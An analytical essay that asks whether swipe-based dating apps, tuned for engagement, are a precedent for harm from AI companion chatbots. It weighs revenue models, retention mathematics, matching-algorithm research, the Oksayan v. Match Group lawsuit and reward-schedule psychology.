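# Swipe-based dating and hookup apps as a precedent for AI companions optimised for engagement

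## The two products and the argument that links them

A swipe app is a dating or hookup app that shows one profile at a time, which the user accepts or rejects with a swipe. Tinder, which launched in 2012, made the format popular. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika, Character.AI and Talkie are among the best known. The comparison is not obvious, because a swipe app introduces people to each other, while a companion talks with the user itself. Critics draw it because companies in both markets track how long people stay and how often they come back, and because swipe apps have had more than a decade to help or harm their users. They argue that if an industry that tried to increase those numbers left its users lonelier and no nearer to a partner, chatbot companies that try to increase the same numbers will probably do the same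 to theirs.

### From profile to meeting

A new user of a swipe app uploads photographs, writes a short bio and sets limits on age and distance. The app then shows a profile. Swiping right accepts it, swiping left rejects it, and either swipe brings up the next one. Two users match only if each swipes right on the other. The app then notifies them and opens a chat. If the chat goes well, they arrange to meet. The meeting takes place outside the app, and the company learns of it only if one of them reports it.

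Older dating websites worked more slowly. eHarmony asked its members 258 questions to build their profiles and suggest matches, according to Ershov, Fong and Yildirim's *What Happens When Dating Goes Online* (2026). With swiping, looking at a candidate took much less effort, but users knew less about each one.

Most of this is free for the user. Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, lists what Tinder charges for in its annual report, the *Form 10-K* for 2025. Free users get a limited number of right swipes and unlimited messages. Subscribers can get unlimited right swipes and see who has already accepted them. Users can also individually buy a Boost, which promotes their profile for a while, or a Super Like, which draws one particular person's attention to it. Subscriptions across the company's apps generally run from one week to six months. Match Group's results announcement,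 *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations*, reports revenue of $3,487 million in 2025, of which $3,415 million came directly from users. About 14.2 million people were paying at any one time, at roughly $20 a month each.

These customers buy better odds of a match, or a quicker route to one, and they pay the same whether or not they meet anybody. That may or may not give the company a reason to keep them single. Match Group says that users who succeed bring in new ones by word of mouth.

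### Dating apps, hookup apps and the grid

The labels "dating app" and "hookup app" describe what people want from a service more than how it works. In the narrow sense, a dating app serves people looking for a relationship, and a hookup app serves people looking for casual sex. Hinge markets itself to the first group with the slogan "Designed to be Deleted". Tinder has a reputation as a hookup app, which it disputes. In 2015 it told its critics that most of its users wanted "meaningful connections". Ershov and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort platforms by purpose and checked a random portion of the results by hand. They classed eHarmony and Coffee Meets Bagel as relationship-minded, and Tinder and Bumble as casual.

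Users also move between dating and hookups. Grindr's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes people who use the app for casual connections, dating and travel, "often all within the same week".

Grindr, which mainly serves gay and bisexual men, is probably the best-known hookup app. Users see a grid of nearby profiles, which the company calls the cascade, and can write to any of them without a match (Grindr, *Form 10-K*, 2026), so it is not a swipe app. Research on Grindr is therefore relevant to hookup apps in general but provides little evidence about swiping or matching. Some studies cannot separate hookup apps from swipe apps. Ershov and colleagues, for instance, count visits to all dating apps together because so many people use several at once.

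The difference in purpose matters a good deal for the argument because the company's usage logs could be identical for a user who is getting what they want and one who isn't. Someone who gets a casual date and returns the next week for another has had what they came for, but the same weekly return may be a sign that a search for a spouse is going badly.

### The same steps with a chatbot

The user of an AI companion starts by choosing a ready-made character or designing one. They write or speak to it and get an answer within seconds, without swiping through strangers or waiting for a match. Replika's website advertises a companion that is "Always here to listen and talk". Some products keep a record of what the user has told them and draw on it later, and some message the user first. New York's 2025 law on companion chatbots refers to both features, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's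 *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. California's slightly broader law covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

A user who wanted a partner can leave a swipe app satisfied, but a conversation with an AI companion doesn't lead to a meeting and can go on indefinitely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls this the absence of natural endpoints and treats it as one of the traits most worth studying. The paper defines companions more broadly than most, as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. This definition covers ChatGPT, and there is some reason to include it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company later gave paying customers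 access to it again, as Claypool recounts in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen.

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, one-off purchases and advertisements, in varying proportions. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Talkie (called Xingye in China), gave one of the few detailed accounts in a draft prospectus published before it listed its shares in Hong Kong. Talkie had about 20 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. About 1.4 million users paid for something in that time, spending about $5 each on average. Most of Talkie's revenue came from advertising, unlike Tinder's.

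| Company or app | Period | Revenue | Paid by users | Mainly advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Group | 2025 | $3,487m | 98% | 2% |
| Grindr | 2025 | $440m | 83% | 17% |
| Talkie (MiniMax) | Jan–Sept 2025 | $18.75m | 40% | 60% |

Talkie earns money each time a user views or clicks an advertisement, so extra minutes of use can raise its revenue fairly directly. By contrast, a Tinder subscription brings in the same sum whether the subscriber opens the app once a week or thirty times a day, as long as they renew. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven firms, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots "monetize user engagement".

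### Session length, return visits and retention

Engagement is how much people use a product. Session length (the time between opening the product and leaving it) and return visits (the number of times a user comes back in a given period) capture most of it. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given time.

Suppose 1,000 people install an app on the same day and 200 of them are still using it thirty days later, so thirty-day retention is 20%. Among those 200, Ana opens the app six times a day for four minutes each time, and Ben opens it once a day for 24 minutes. Both spend 24 minutes a day on it, but Ana's habit is the one people complain about in swipe apps, while Ben's looks more like a long talk with a companion. Retention also doesn't measure why people left. It would be 20% whether 100 of the 800 who left had found a partner and 700 had given up, or 700 had found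 a partner and 100 had given up.

Published usage figures need the same care. Grindr reports an average of 67 minutes a day on its app, and Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes, 18 more than TikTok. Neither figure shows whether people used the app in one long session or many short ones. Part of Ershov and colleagues' data recorded each time someone opened a dating app but not how long they used it. MiniMax counts a device as active in a month if it performed a single action, so someone who opened Talkie once by mistake counts the same as someone who talks to it every night. The California law does provide a marker for long sessions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours.

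Companies also use "engagement" more loosely. Match Group's "core engagement metric" for Tinder counts conversations, and it rose 4% in the year to December 2025. The number of conversations is closer to what daters want from the app than the number of minutes they spend on it.

Almost every online business measures engagement, if only by logging visits. Engagement becomes an optimisation target only when a company or a training process changes the product to raise it. The case against swipe apps depends on their makers having done this.

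### Five premises

Set out in full, the argument from swipe apps to AI companions runs as follows.

1. Companies build swipe apps to raise return visits, even where this works against users' own aims.
2. The rewards in these apps produce repeated short bursts of use, beyond what users intend.
3. This use draws people away from their long-term goals.
4. It leaves them worse off.
5. AI companions that companies tune for engagement share the features responsible.

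The conclusion is that such companions will probably cause similar harm.

Premise 1 concerns companies and their motives. Premise 2 is a psychological claim that relies on the idea of an intermittent reward, which follows only some actions, so the user cannot tell which ones will bring it. A match is such a reward because it may come on the next swipe or the fiftieth. Premise 3 is that using the product causes a goal shift, in which the aim a person came with gives way to a different aim or to use for its own sake. Press critics made roughly this charge in the mid-2010s when, as Ershov and colleagues recount, they blamed the "instant gratification" of the apps for promoting hookups at the expense of stable relationships. Premise 4 needs separate support, since a person can drift from looking for a spouse to enjoying casual dates and be content.

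The whole comparison depends on premise 5, and the hard part is identifying "the features responsible". To check whether companions share those features, we first need to know which parts of a swipe app did the damage. If it was the unpredictability of matches, a chatbot that answers every message lacks that feature, at least in that form. If the damage came from a company adjusting its product week after week to raise a usage figure, a companion could have the same fault in full, however little it looks like Tinder.

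The premises can also fail separately. People might swipe far more than they mean to and still find partners at the usual rate, which would make premise 2 true and premise 3 false. Even if the argument fails, AI companions might do harm in a different way, such as crowding out, where time with a product replaces time with other people. Claypool reaches much the same conclusion without appealing to dating apps, arguing that businesses that gain from more users, longer use and more personal disclosures have a strong incentive to exploit whatever makes people overuse their products. The swipe-app precedent is an attempt to support that sort of reasoning with evidence from an earlier product.

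### Four tests for the harm pattern

The kind of harm that the argument predicts, the harm pattern for short, has four parts, and each needs its own evidence.

The first is unintended use, which means that people spend more time on the product, or return to it more often, than they mean to. Heavy use alone does not establish this, because if Grindr's users want to spend an hour a day there, 67 minutes is close to what they intend. The second is that users miss the goals they state themselves, or reach them later than they otherwise would. Goals that an outsider thinks everyone should have, such as finding a spouse, do not count. The third is lower wellbeing, such as more loneliness or depression or less satisfaction with life, lasting longer than a single bad evening. The fourth is that the company's design of the product causes the other three.

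Many cases meet only one or two of these conditions. A person who reads a thriller until three in the morning has read more than they intended, but few people would call the novel harmful. Someone in a small town with hardly any single people may search for years on even the best possible app and find no one. They have missed their goal and are probably unhappy about it, but the app's design didn't cause that.

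### Access, heavy use and design

Much of the disagreement about both products comes from treating three questions as one. Does access to the product make people worse off than no access? Does heavy use make them worse off than light use? Does designing the product for engagement make them worse off than another design would?

An AI companion can make its user better off than having none, yet worse off than a better-designed one would. Imagine a lonely man whose wellbeing, on a ten-point scale, would be 5 with no companion, 6 with the one he has, and 7 with a version that its maker had not tuned for long sessions. Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if its user is worse off than he would be either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. By that standard this companion is harmful, even though taking it away would hurt him. A regulator who looked only at whether he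 benefits from having it would leave the product alone, while one who looked only at its design might ban it and return him to 5.

Heavy use is the easiest of the three to study, since researchers can ask people in a survey how long they spend on an app and how they feel, but it is also the easiest to misread. Claypool cites a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly 1,000 people, in which those who spent more time each day with a chatbot were lonelier and socialised less. Claypool takes this to suggest that reliance on companions can worsen loneliness. That may be right, but the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer.

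A selection effect is a difference between users and non-users, or between heavy and light users, that existed before anyone opened the product. For example, according to a Harvard case study that Claypool describes, Replika's own research found that its heavy users tended to be people who were already struggling with bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job. A survey comparing them with light users would show the heavy users doing worse even if Replika had no effect. It could show the same if Replika were helping, as long as the help was smaller than the initial gap. Surveying the same people again a few months later reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone in the middle of a divorce may be getting worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

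Random assignment deals with this, but each question needs its own experiment. To test the effect of access, researchers would give the product to some people and withhold it from others. To test the effect of heavy use, they would also have to set how much time people spent on it. To test the effect of design, a company could switch off notifications for a random half of its users, then compare the two halves some months later on how much they had used the app, whether they had got what they came for, and how they felt. Even a clear result would apply only to notifications, not to the rest of the design.

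## Whether dating companies gain by keeping users single

The usual argument for premise 1 is that two people who meet on Tinder and stay together are two lost customers, so the company earns more if they never meet. But people who meet nobody also stop paying, and they are unlikely to recommend the app to their friends. A company that wants long subscriptions has to limit both kinds of loss, and a change that reduces one may increase the other.

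### Two ways to leave

Suppose each month a user has a chance *s* of leaving with a partner and a chance *f* of giving up. If those chances stay constant, the average stay is 1/(*s* + *f*) months, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The share of users who leave with a partner is *s*/(*s* + *f*). The table compares four versions of an imaginary app that charges $20 a month, roughly what Match Group's paying users spend.

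| Version | *s* | *f* | Average stay | Leave with a partner | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 months | 25% | $100 |
| Decent | 0.08 | 0.07 | 6.7 months | 53% | $133 |
| Excellent | 0.15 | 0.07 | 4.5 months | 68% | $91 |
| Stalling | 0.03 | 0.07 | 10 months | 30% | $200 |

Improving the poor app until it becomes the decent one benefits both users and the company. The company might remove fake profiles and show people candidates who are likely to reply. The share of users who leave with a partner then doubles, and the company still earns a third more from each user because fewer people give up and leave early.

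After that, the interests of the company and its users diverge. If the engineers raise the monthly chance of finding a partner from 8% to 15%, and people give up at the same rate as before, revenue per user falls to $91, less than the poor app earned. If they instead hold back good candidates, as in the stalling app critics have in mind, the chance drops to 3% and revenue per user rises to $200.

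The assumption that users of the stalling app give up no sooner is doubtful, because people who get nowhere lose patience. Holding back partners benefits the company only if *f* rises by less than *s* falls. Between the decent app and the stalling one, *s* falls by five percentage points, so if *f* rises from 7% to 12% or more, the company has made its users worse off and gained nothing. Premise 1 therefore depends heavily on how many more people quit when an app gets worse at producing couples, which is hard to observe from outside.

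The model also assumes that users want to leave. Someone who wants casual dates and keeps getting them has no reason to leave, so the company can satisfy this user and keep the subscription. The conflict should be strongest in apps for people who want one lasting relationship, such as Hinge, even though it advertises itself as "designed to be deleted".

### Word of mouth, price and rivals

A user who leaves with a partner may still be worth something to the company. Suppose each such user brings in *r* new users who would not otherwise have joined and who behave like the original user. If we count these recruits and the people they recruit in turn, each original user is worth 1/(*f* + (1 − *r*)*s*) months of subscription.

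With *r* at one half, the stalling app is still worth the most, at 11.8 months, compared with 9.1 for the decent app and 6.9 for the excellent one. At *r* = 1, *s* drops out of the formula and all three are worth 14.3 months. Above that the order reverses, and at *r* = 1.2 the excellent app is worth 25 months and the stalling one 15.6. So matching people quickly loses the company money unless each user who leaves with a partner brings in at least one new customer on average. Match Group tells investors that all its brands rely on recommendations to some degree, but also that it has had to spend more on marketing over time to attract and retain users. Word of mouth does give it a reason to produce couples, but we don't know how strong that reason is.

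A higher price could have a similar effect. At $30 a month the excellent app would earn $136 per user, slightly more than the decent app earns at $20. But customers would have to believe in the better odds before paying, and one person can't judge an app's odds well from a few months of use.

Competition makes keeping users single less profitable, because users who are making no progress will give up sooner if they can easily switch to a rival app. Match Group's annual report says that switching costs are low and that customers like to use several services at once, which it describes as an advantage for a company with many brands. Someone who leaves Tinder for Hinge is still a Match Group customer, so the number of apps in the app store overstates how much competition there is.

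In 2025 the company changed its strategy to put more weight on "user outcomes", particularly for women, in order to raise revenue in the long run. It warned investors that some of the new features had reduced both revenue and user numbers in the short term. It also removed Tinder accounts that people were not using for dating and asked for more proof of identity. Both steps reduced Tinder's user numbers, which were already falling. A company that cared only about this quarter's user count would not have made these changes. But in warning investors, the company also admitted that better results for users can reduce revenue, at least for a while. And a company whose customers are leaving in frustration has a strong reason to turn a poor app into a decent one, so the new strategy is little evidence of whether it would go on to build an excellent one.

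### Ranking profiles for retention

Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, checked whether people who logged in to a large Japanese dating platform in February 2025 logged in again in March. Those with few matches in February were much more likely to have left, and the first few matches made far more difference than later ones. This suggests that a company that wants to keep its users should get each of them at least a few matches, which is also what most of them want.

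The pattern may exaggerate how much matches matter because of a selection effect. Someone who barely opened the app in February would have had few matches and might well have stayed away in March whatever the app did. The login figure, like any measure of retention, also does not separate *s* from *f*.

According to Kishimoto and colleagues, most matching algorithms are designed to produce as many matches as possible. Matches then go disproportionately to people who are already popular, and many others get hardly any and leave. The researchers built an algorithm called MRet ("Matching for Retention") that optimises for retention instead. It estimates how each user's chance of staying changes with the number of matches they get. When someone logs in, it calculates how much a likely match with each candidate would raise both people's chances of staying, adds the two gains and shows the candidates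 with the highest totals first.

Write R(*m*) for a person's chance of staying after *m* matches, and *p* for the chance that user *x* and candidate *y* would match. For a single recommendation, the quantity to maximise is

[R*x*(*mx* + *p*) − R*x*(*mx*)] + [R*y*(*my* + *p*) − R*y*(*my*)].

Finding the best list of candidates would take too long on a real platform, so MRet approximates it by scoring each candidate separately and sorting them by score. This approximation relies on the assumption that each extra match adds less to retention than the one before.

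Say Carla logs in, and one more match would raise her chance of staying on the app by 2 percentage points. Evan has a 60% chance of matching with her, but he already has ten matches, and another would raise his chance of staying by only 1 point. Dan has a 30% chance of matching with her and no matches yet, and a first match would raise his chance of staying by 20 points. MRet's score is roughly 0.6 × (2 + 1) = 1.8 points for Evan and 0.3 × (2 + 20) = 6.6 for Dan. MRet would show Dan to Carla first, while an algorithm that maximises matches would show her Evan.

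Kishimoto and colleagues tested this in two simulations. In the first, with 1,000 invented users on each side, MRet retained more people than three alternatives: maximising matches, showing profiles at random, and a "fair" method that gave people exposure in proportion to their appeal. MRet produced only about 70% as many matches as the match-maximising method, which retained hardly more users than random selection despite producing far more matches. The second simulation used records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the Japanese platform. The researchers estimated the outcome for pairs who had never seen each other and took the retention curves from 60,000 other records. MRet again retained the most users. Maximising matches came second this time, because matches were so rare that the other two methods produced too few.

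In both simulations users stay or leave according to a curve that the researchers supplied, so the results show that MRet exploits such a curve well if one exists. The researchers did not test MRet on live users or record who found a partner. The missing 30% of matches could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on who would have received them. If they would have gone to people like Evan, who may have more matches than he can answer, spreading matches more widely could lead to more couples. If they would have joined well-suited people whom the algorithm expected to stay anyway, there could be fewer couples. MRet's score has no term for how well two people would get on, and it counts someone who leaves with a partner as a loss.

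Two of the seven researchers work for CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, and the group describes retention as the "ultimate goal" of most such platforms. This supports premise 1's claim that companies want people to return, but not its claim that they work against users. MRet treats both sides of the market as equally important, but in discussing possible extensions, the researchers point out that men are often the paying side in online dating, so a platform may care more about retaining them. If a company weighted the scores accordingly, it would choose which men to show to women partly by how likely each man seemed to cancel.

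### How good a match the company would choose

Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, start from the suspicion that matchmakers provide poor matches so that clients stay longer and pay more, and analyse when they would do so. *Do Dating Apps Really Want You to Find Love?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article about the same research, explains that customers who have a series of flings keep paying their monthly fees, while those who settle down tend to delete their accounts. A company may therefore see little point in paying for an algorithm that is better at finding lasting love.

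Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues (2019) modelled this suspicion mathematically in *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners*. Each match has a quality *u* between 0 and 1. They assume that nobody returns to the site after a worthless match, because the service is no good, or after a perfect one, because there is no need. The chance of returning is highest somewhere in between, at *u* = 0.5 if it follows the curve *u*(1 − *u*). A monopolist who wanted as many people as possible to come back would therefore aim for mediocre matches that give people hope without ending their search.

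Abeliuk and colleagues compare the total match quality that this monopolist would deliver with the highest total possible. They call the worst-case ratio the price of anarchy, a term from game theory. For the simple curve, they prove that the monopolist delivers at least 18% of the highest possible total, however many users the site has. This guarantee is weak, and it is not an estimate of what people lose on any real app, since the typical loss could be much smaller than the worst one.

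They also ran an experiment with slot machines in place of partners. Each participant got a machine with an unknown average payout and played up to ten rounds. In every round they could keep the machine, ask for a different one, or stop and take six cents for each round left. One algorithm assigned machines to maximise participants' total winnings. A second, which the researchers call "selfish", learned from earlier choices which payouts led people to ask for a new machine, and assigned machines to maximise the number of those requests.

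Participants did slightly worse with the selfish algorithm than with machines assigned at random. They also made at least 50% more requests for a new machine than with the algorithm that maximised winnings. When good machines were scarcest, they earned on average only what they would have got by not playing, yet they were not significantly more likely to quit. This is the best evidence here that stalling can work, because it bears on the doubtful assumption in the leaving-rate model. The service got worse, but quitting did not rise enough to cancel the gain in requests.

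I would not put much weight on this experiment as a guide to Tinder, though. Its algorithm had the average payout of every machine for every player. A dating company doesn't know in advance which two strangers will be happy together, so it would find it hard to hold back the best matches. People may also put up with more disappointment over ten rounds for a few cents than over a year of bad dates.

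In a second version of the model, the company has rivals instead of a monopoly, and the worse a user's match, the more likely they are to search with a rival next. The most profitable match quality then depends on how likely those users are to return. With the same simple curve, it is 0.7 if a user who has left has an 11% chance of returning in each period, and 0.9 if the chance is 1%. As the chance approaches zero, the most profitable quality approaches a perfect match. Real daters often reinstall an app a few months after deleting it, or keep using it alongside others, so the true chance may be well above 1%. Competition probably helps users, but less than it would if those who left almost never returned.

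*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) finds that a monopolist platform has no incentive to keep people unmatched for longer by distorting whom they meet, even when it collects fees only while they are unmatched. In the paper's model, the monopolist offers a menu of options, each with its own fee and its own mix of people to meet. The simple argument about lost customers omits this kind of pricing because it assumes that the monthly fee stays fixed when the quality of the service changes.

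In an extension of the same model, however, the platform does have a reason to slow some people down. If it can also control how often users meet anyone, it gains by making the cheaper option slower, so that people willing to pay for the better option don't choose the cheaper one. Tinder similarly limits right swipes for free users and sells unlimited ones. Users on the cheaper option lose out, and the company gains from the contrast between the two services without needing to keep its best customers single.

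A dating app may limit choice because its customers prefer it, rather than to keep them single. *Competing by Restricting Choice* (Halaburda, Piskorski and Yıldırım, 2017) models a dating platform that shows people fewer candidates than its rivals do and charges more. When a platform shows everyone more candidates, each user has more choice but also faces more competition, because the candidates have more choice too. Users with poor prospects elsewhere may prefer a platform where the people they like have fewer alternatives. They will pay extra for it, and both kinds of platform can survive. An app that shows ten profiles a day could therefore be holding back the good ones or selling what its customers want, and the number of profiles alone is not enough to tell which.

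### Oksayan v. Match Group

On Valentine's Day 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California. Their central claim, quoted in *Dateless?* (Ortutay, 2024), was that the company's game-like features "lock users into a perpetual pay-to-play loop". The case, *Oksayan v. MatchGroup*, concerned Tinder, Hinge and The League, a more exclusive app. The plaintiffs wanted to represent everyone in the United States who had bought a subscription to any of the three in the previous four years.

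According to *Tinder, Hinge Lawsuit Claims Dating Apps Are Intentionally Designed to Be Addictive* (2024), the plaintiffs alleged that Match Group imposed "artificial usage bottlenecks" on free users to make them subscribe, and that it used a secret algorithm to reward compulsive use. They said it advertised the apps as a way to find relationships off the apps while doing all it could to keep subscribers on them. Their claims included negligent design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and unjust enrichment, according to Top Class Actions' *Oksayan, et al. v. MatchGroup Inc* (2024).

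Match Group openly describes the limit on free swipes in its annual report, so only the allegations about motive and the algorithm needed proof.

Match Group called the claims "preposterous" and said that countless people had deleted its apps after starting relationships through them. That is surely true, but it does not refute the claims, because in the table above 30% of users leave even the stalling app with a partner. The plaintiffs' experience does not prove the claims either, since people could also pay for years and stay single on an app that was not stalling them but had few suitable people nearby.

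The court never weighed any of this. Match Group also argued that the plaintiffs had all accepted arbitration agreements when they opened their accounts, as Berg reported in *Tinder, Hinge Seek Arb. In 'Preposterous' Addictive Apps Suit* (2024). In December 2024 a magistrate judge sent the claims to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial, and put the lawsuit on hold. A year later, MLex's *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling* (2025) reported that the case was over.

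No court ruled on whether the apps are addictive or whether Match Group designed them to keep people single. A trial might have forced the company to hand over its internal experiments on ranking profiles. Those could have shown whether it ever tested a change that produced more couples and then dropped it because subscriptions fell.

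## What intermittent rewards and notifications do to users

Premise 2 is that the rewards in swipe apps produce short bursts of use beyond what users intend. This could be true even if nobody designed the apps to do so. Critics usually support the premise by comparing the apps to slot machines. The comparison yields predictions because psychologists classify rewards by the rule that determines when they arrive, and different rules produce different behaviour.

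### Matches as a reward schedule

On a fixed-ratio schedule, a reward follows every *n*th action, as when a café card earns a free coffee after every ten purchases (*n* = 10). On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of actions between rewards varies unpredictably around an average of *n*. In the simplest version, each action has the same chance *p* of a reward whatever happened before, so the average wait is 1/*p* actions. A slot machine works this way. After fifty losing pulls, the next is no more likely to win than the first, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. In laboratory experiments, animals on fixed-ratio schedules tend to pause after each reward, while animals on variable-ratio schedules respond quickly with little pause. When the rewards end, animals on variable-ratio schedules also keep responding longer than animals that had been rewarded for every action.

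Matches are unpredictable too, but their odds are not fixed. *Towards a statistical physics of dating apps* (2021) models them as depending on how attractive users are, how picky they are, and how visible the app makes them to one another. Suppose Omar accepts half the profiles he sees, and 2% of the women he accepts also accept him. His chance of a match is 1% per profile, and he has a 37% chance of getting through 100 profiles without one. Priya accepts one profile in ten, and 60% of those men accept her, so she gets a match about every 17 profiles. Omar's experience is much more like playing a slot machine than Priya's, because most of her right swipes lead to a match and only 2% of his do.

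Omar can also improve his odds, which a gambler can't. If he accepted everyone, and the extra women were as likely to accept him, he would double his matches. Better photographs might help too. *A First Look at User Activity on Tinder* (2016) monitored how people reacted to a set of profiles on the app. Women were so selective that men got few matches, but simple changes such as adding pictures made profiles substantially more popular, particularly men's.

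If swiping works like a slot machine, a man who gets no matches should eventually give up, because nothing rewards him for continuing. This fits the finding by Kishimoto and colleagues that people with few matches were much more likely to leave. The comparison should apply best to users who get just enough matches to keep hoping.

If the other person has already accepted Omar, his right swipe produces a match at once. Otherwise, any match comes hours or days later, when she sees his profile, and he may be asleep. The delayed match then rewards him for opening the app to check. This resembles a variable-interval schedule, on which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and the next action collects it. Checking twice as often doesn't bring twice as many rewards, and animals on such schedules respond steadily but more slowly than on variable-ratio ones. A swipe app combines both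 schedules, and the variable-interval part may explain return visits better than the comparison with slot machines does.

Some critics go further and say that companies deliberately control how many matches users get. Thomas, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *99 + matches but a spark ain’t one*, write that dating apps give newcomers many matches and then "just enough to keep them on the app". They offer no evidence for this, and their survey did not test it. Outsiders have described only one company's ranking method in detail, that of a US dating app with about 800,000 active users. According to Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, the company primarily aimed to produce as many matches as possible. Its algorithm prioritised showing people who had already accepted the user. But the app showed most users only three profiles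 a day, so it is a poor guide to Tinder.

### What the slot-machine comparison predicts

A slot machine reveals a win only when somebody plays it, whereas a match notification tells users about a match that has already happened, so someone who trusts the notifications has no reason to check the app without one. If uncertainty drives the checking, switching notifications off should make people check more. Thomas and colleagues make roughly this argument about Grindr, which they describe as having no push notifications, so that users must open it to look for messages. If notifications instead act as cues that trigger a craving, switching them off should make people check less. Critics who blame both the presence and the absence of notifications need to say which effect is larger.

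Tinder and Bumble limit daily swipes and Hinge limits daily likes, as Rios and colleagues note, whereas casinos don't cap how many times a customer can play a slot machine each day. Bumble says its limit encourages "more intentional swiping". Limits cut some sessions short, but they may also bring people back the next day for a new allowance or persuade them to pay. If limits work as Bumble says, users should become choosier and spend less time on the app overall, but if they work by drawing people back, return visits should rise enough to make up for the shorter sessions.

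Paid boosts might work like the larger bets gamblers place after a losing streak. If so, people should buy them after a period with few matches and keep buying even when earlier boosts brought nothing. Repeat buying would be better evidence than a single purchase, because paying once for more exposure may be sensible for someone whose profile few people have seen.

In *Dating apps are accused of being ‘addictive’*, an article from the University of Technology Sydney, the clinical psychologist Anastasia Hronis argues that if users saw a long list of profiles at once instead of one at a time, matches would still feel good but the anticipation would be missing. She also expects that people would check an app less if it delivered the past day's matches together at nine each morning. A company could test both ideas on a random sample of its users. Grindr's users spend over an hour a day on the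 app without swiping or matching, so swiping is evidently not necessary for heavy use. However, they differ from Tinder's users in too many ways for the comparison to show what swiping adds.

### Short visits, and the move to the phone

Regular users seem to make short, frequent visits. Bonilla-Zorita, Griffiths and Kuss (2023), in *Dating App Use and Wellbeing*, had 22 people copy their usage figures from their phones for a week. The participants averaged 19 launches and 28 minutes a day, or about a minute and a half per launch. Thomas and colleagues cite an older press figure for Tinder of eleven logins a day, each lasting up to eight minutes.

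Many people who use dating apps don't open them every day. *Swipe-based dating applications use and its association with mental health outcomes*, a 2020 survey, found that 26% of its 129 swipe-app users opened one daily and 31% less than once a week. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 464 Germans aged 16 to 25 who had ever tried a dating app, and only 14% were using one every day. *Dating Application Use and Its Relationship with Mental Health Outcomes*, a 2025 survey of men who have sex with men in Thai cities, found that daily use was more common, at 43% of its 277 current users. Most of these men kept each session under 20 minutes.

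The best evidence on what produces frequent visits comes from a dating website that introduced a mobile app. *Love Unshackled* (Jung, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) matched people who installed the app with similar people who stayed on the website, then compared how each group's behaviour changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups. App users logged in more often and over a wider range of hours, looked at more profiles, sent more messages and got more matches. Men also became more likely to answer a message without first checking the sender's profile, while women checked as often as before. Both men and women approached people of more varied race, education and height.

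The researchers interpret the men's quicker replies as impulsiveness, which is the closest the study comes to what critics describe. But the study doesn't measure whether people used the app more than they meant to, and they presumably wanted more matches. In an earlier version of the work, *Mobile as a Channel* (Jung, Umyarov and colleagues, 2014), women who adopted the app also got more matches per message sent.

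A selection effect could still explain part of the change. Someone might install the app after a break-up because they are about to date more actively, which their past behaviour on the website wouldn't reveal. Even if the app caused all of the change, the study doesn't show which part of the app was responsible. Jui Ramaprasad, one of the researchers, told Haynes in *Romancing the User* that dating companies had "gamified the system" by replacing a one-to-five rating with a swipe. *Falling in Love with Big Data*, an account from the Fox School of Business at Jung's university, mentions instant notifications, location sharing and Tinder's daily allowance of Super Likes. Even without any of these features, an app would get more visits than a website because people carry their phones to bed and to the bathroom.

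### Notifications and mood

Bonilla-Zorita and colleagues ran a small, week-long study that bears directly on notifications. Three times a day, participants rated on a scale of 1 to 5 their mood, their self-esteem and how much they would like to be on their dating app right then, which the researchers called craving. The researchers then checked whether these ratings were associated with the number of notifications, the number of launches and the minutes of use that day.

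| Daily measure | Mood | Self-esteem | Craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| More notifications | Better | Higher | No clear link |
| More minutes | No clear link | No clear link | Higher |
| More launches | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |

The links were weak. Twenty-five more notifications, which would double the daily average, were associated with mood scores less than a tenth of a point higher and self-esteem scores about a tenth of a point higher. Half an hour more on the apps was associated with craving scores about a fifth of a point higher.

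Craving did not rise with notifications, as it should have if they worked as cues for compulsive use. A simple explanation for the better mood is that many of these notifications would have been messages or matches, and people like to hear that somebody is interested in them. Bonilla-Zorita and colleagues did not separate these from automatic notifications, such as reminders to come back, which could have quite a different effect, but they recommend that future studies do so.

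The craving result looks worse for the apps, but people who want to be on an app will naturally spend longer on it, and the study can't show that time on the app came first. The result could also be chance, because the study tested nine hypotheses on only 22 people and this result just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.044).

### Excessive swiping

Thomas and colleagues asked 464 young Germans how far three statements about swiping applied to them, such as "I often think about swiping when I'm doing something else". The average rating was 2.3 out of 5. More frequent users scored higher. Using the apps for a few minutes every day, rather than monthly, was associated with a score roughly 0.7 points higher.

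Participants who scored higher on excessive swiping also compared themselves unfavourably with others more often, feared being single more and felt more overwhelmed by the number of potential partners. Once the researchers took excessive swiping into account, how often participants used the apps had no clear link with any of the three. Whether they swiped by gut feeling or after careful comparison made no significant difference.

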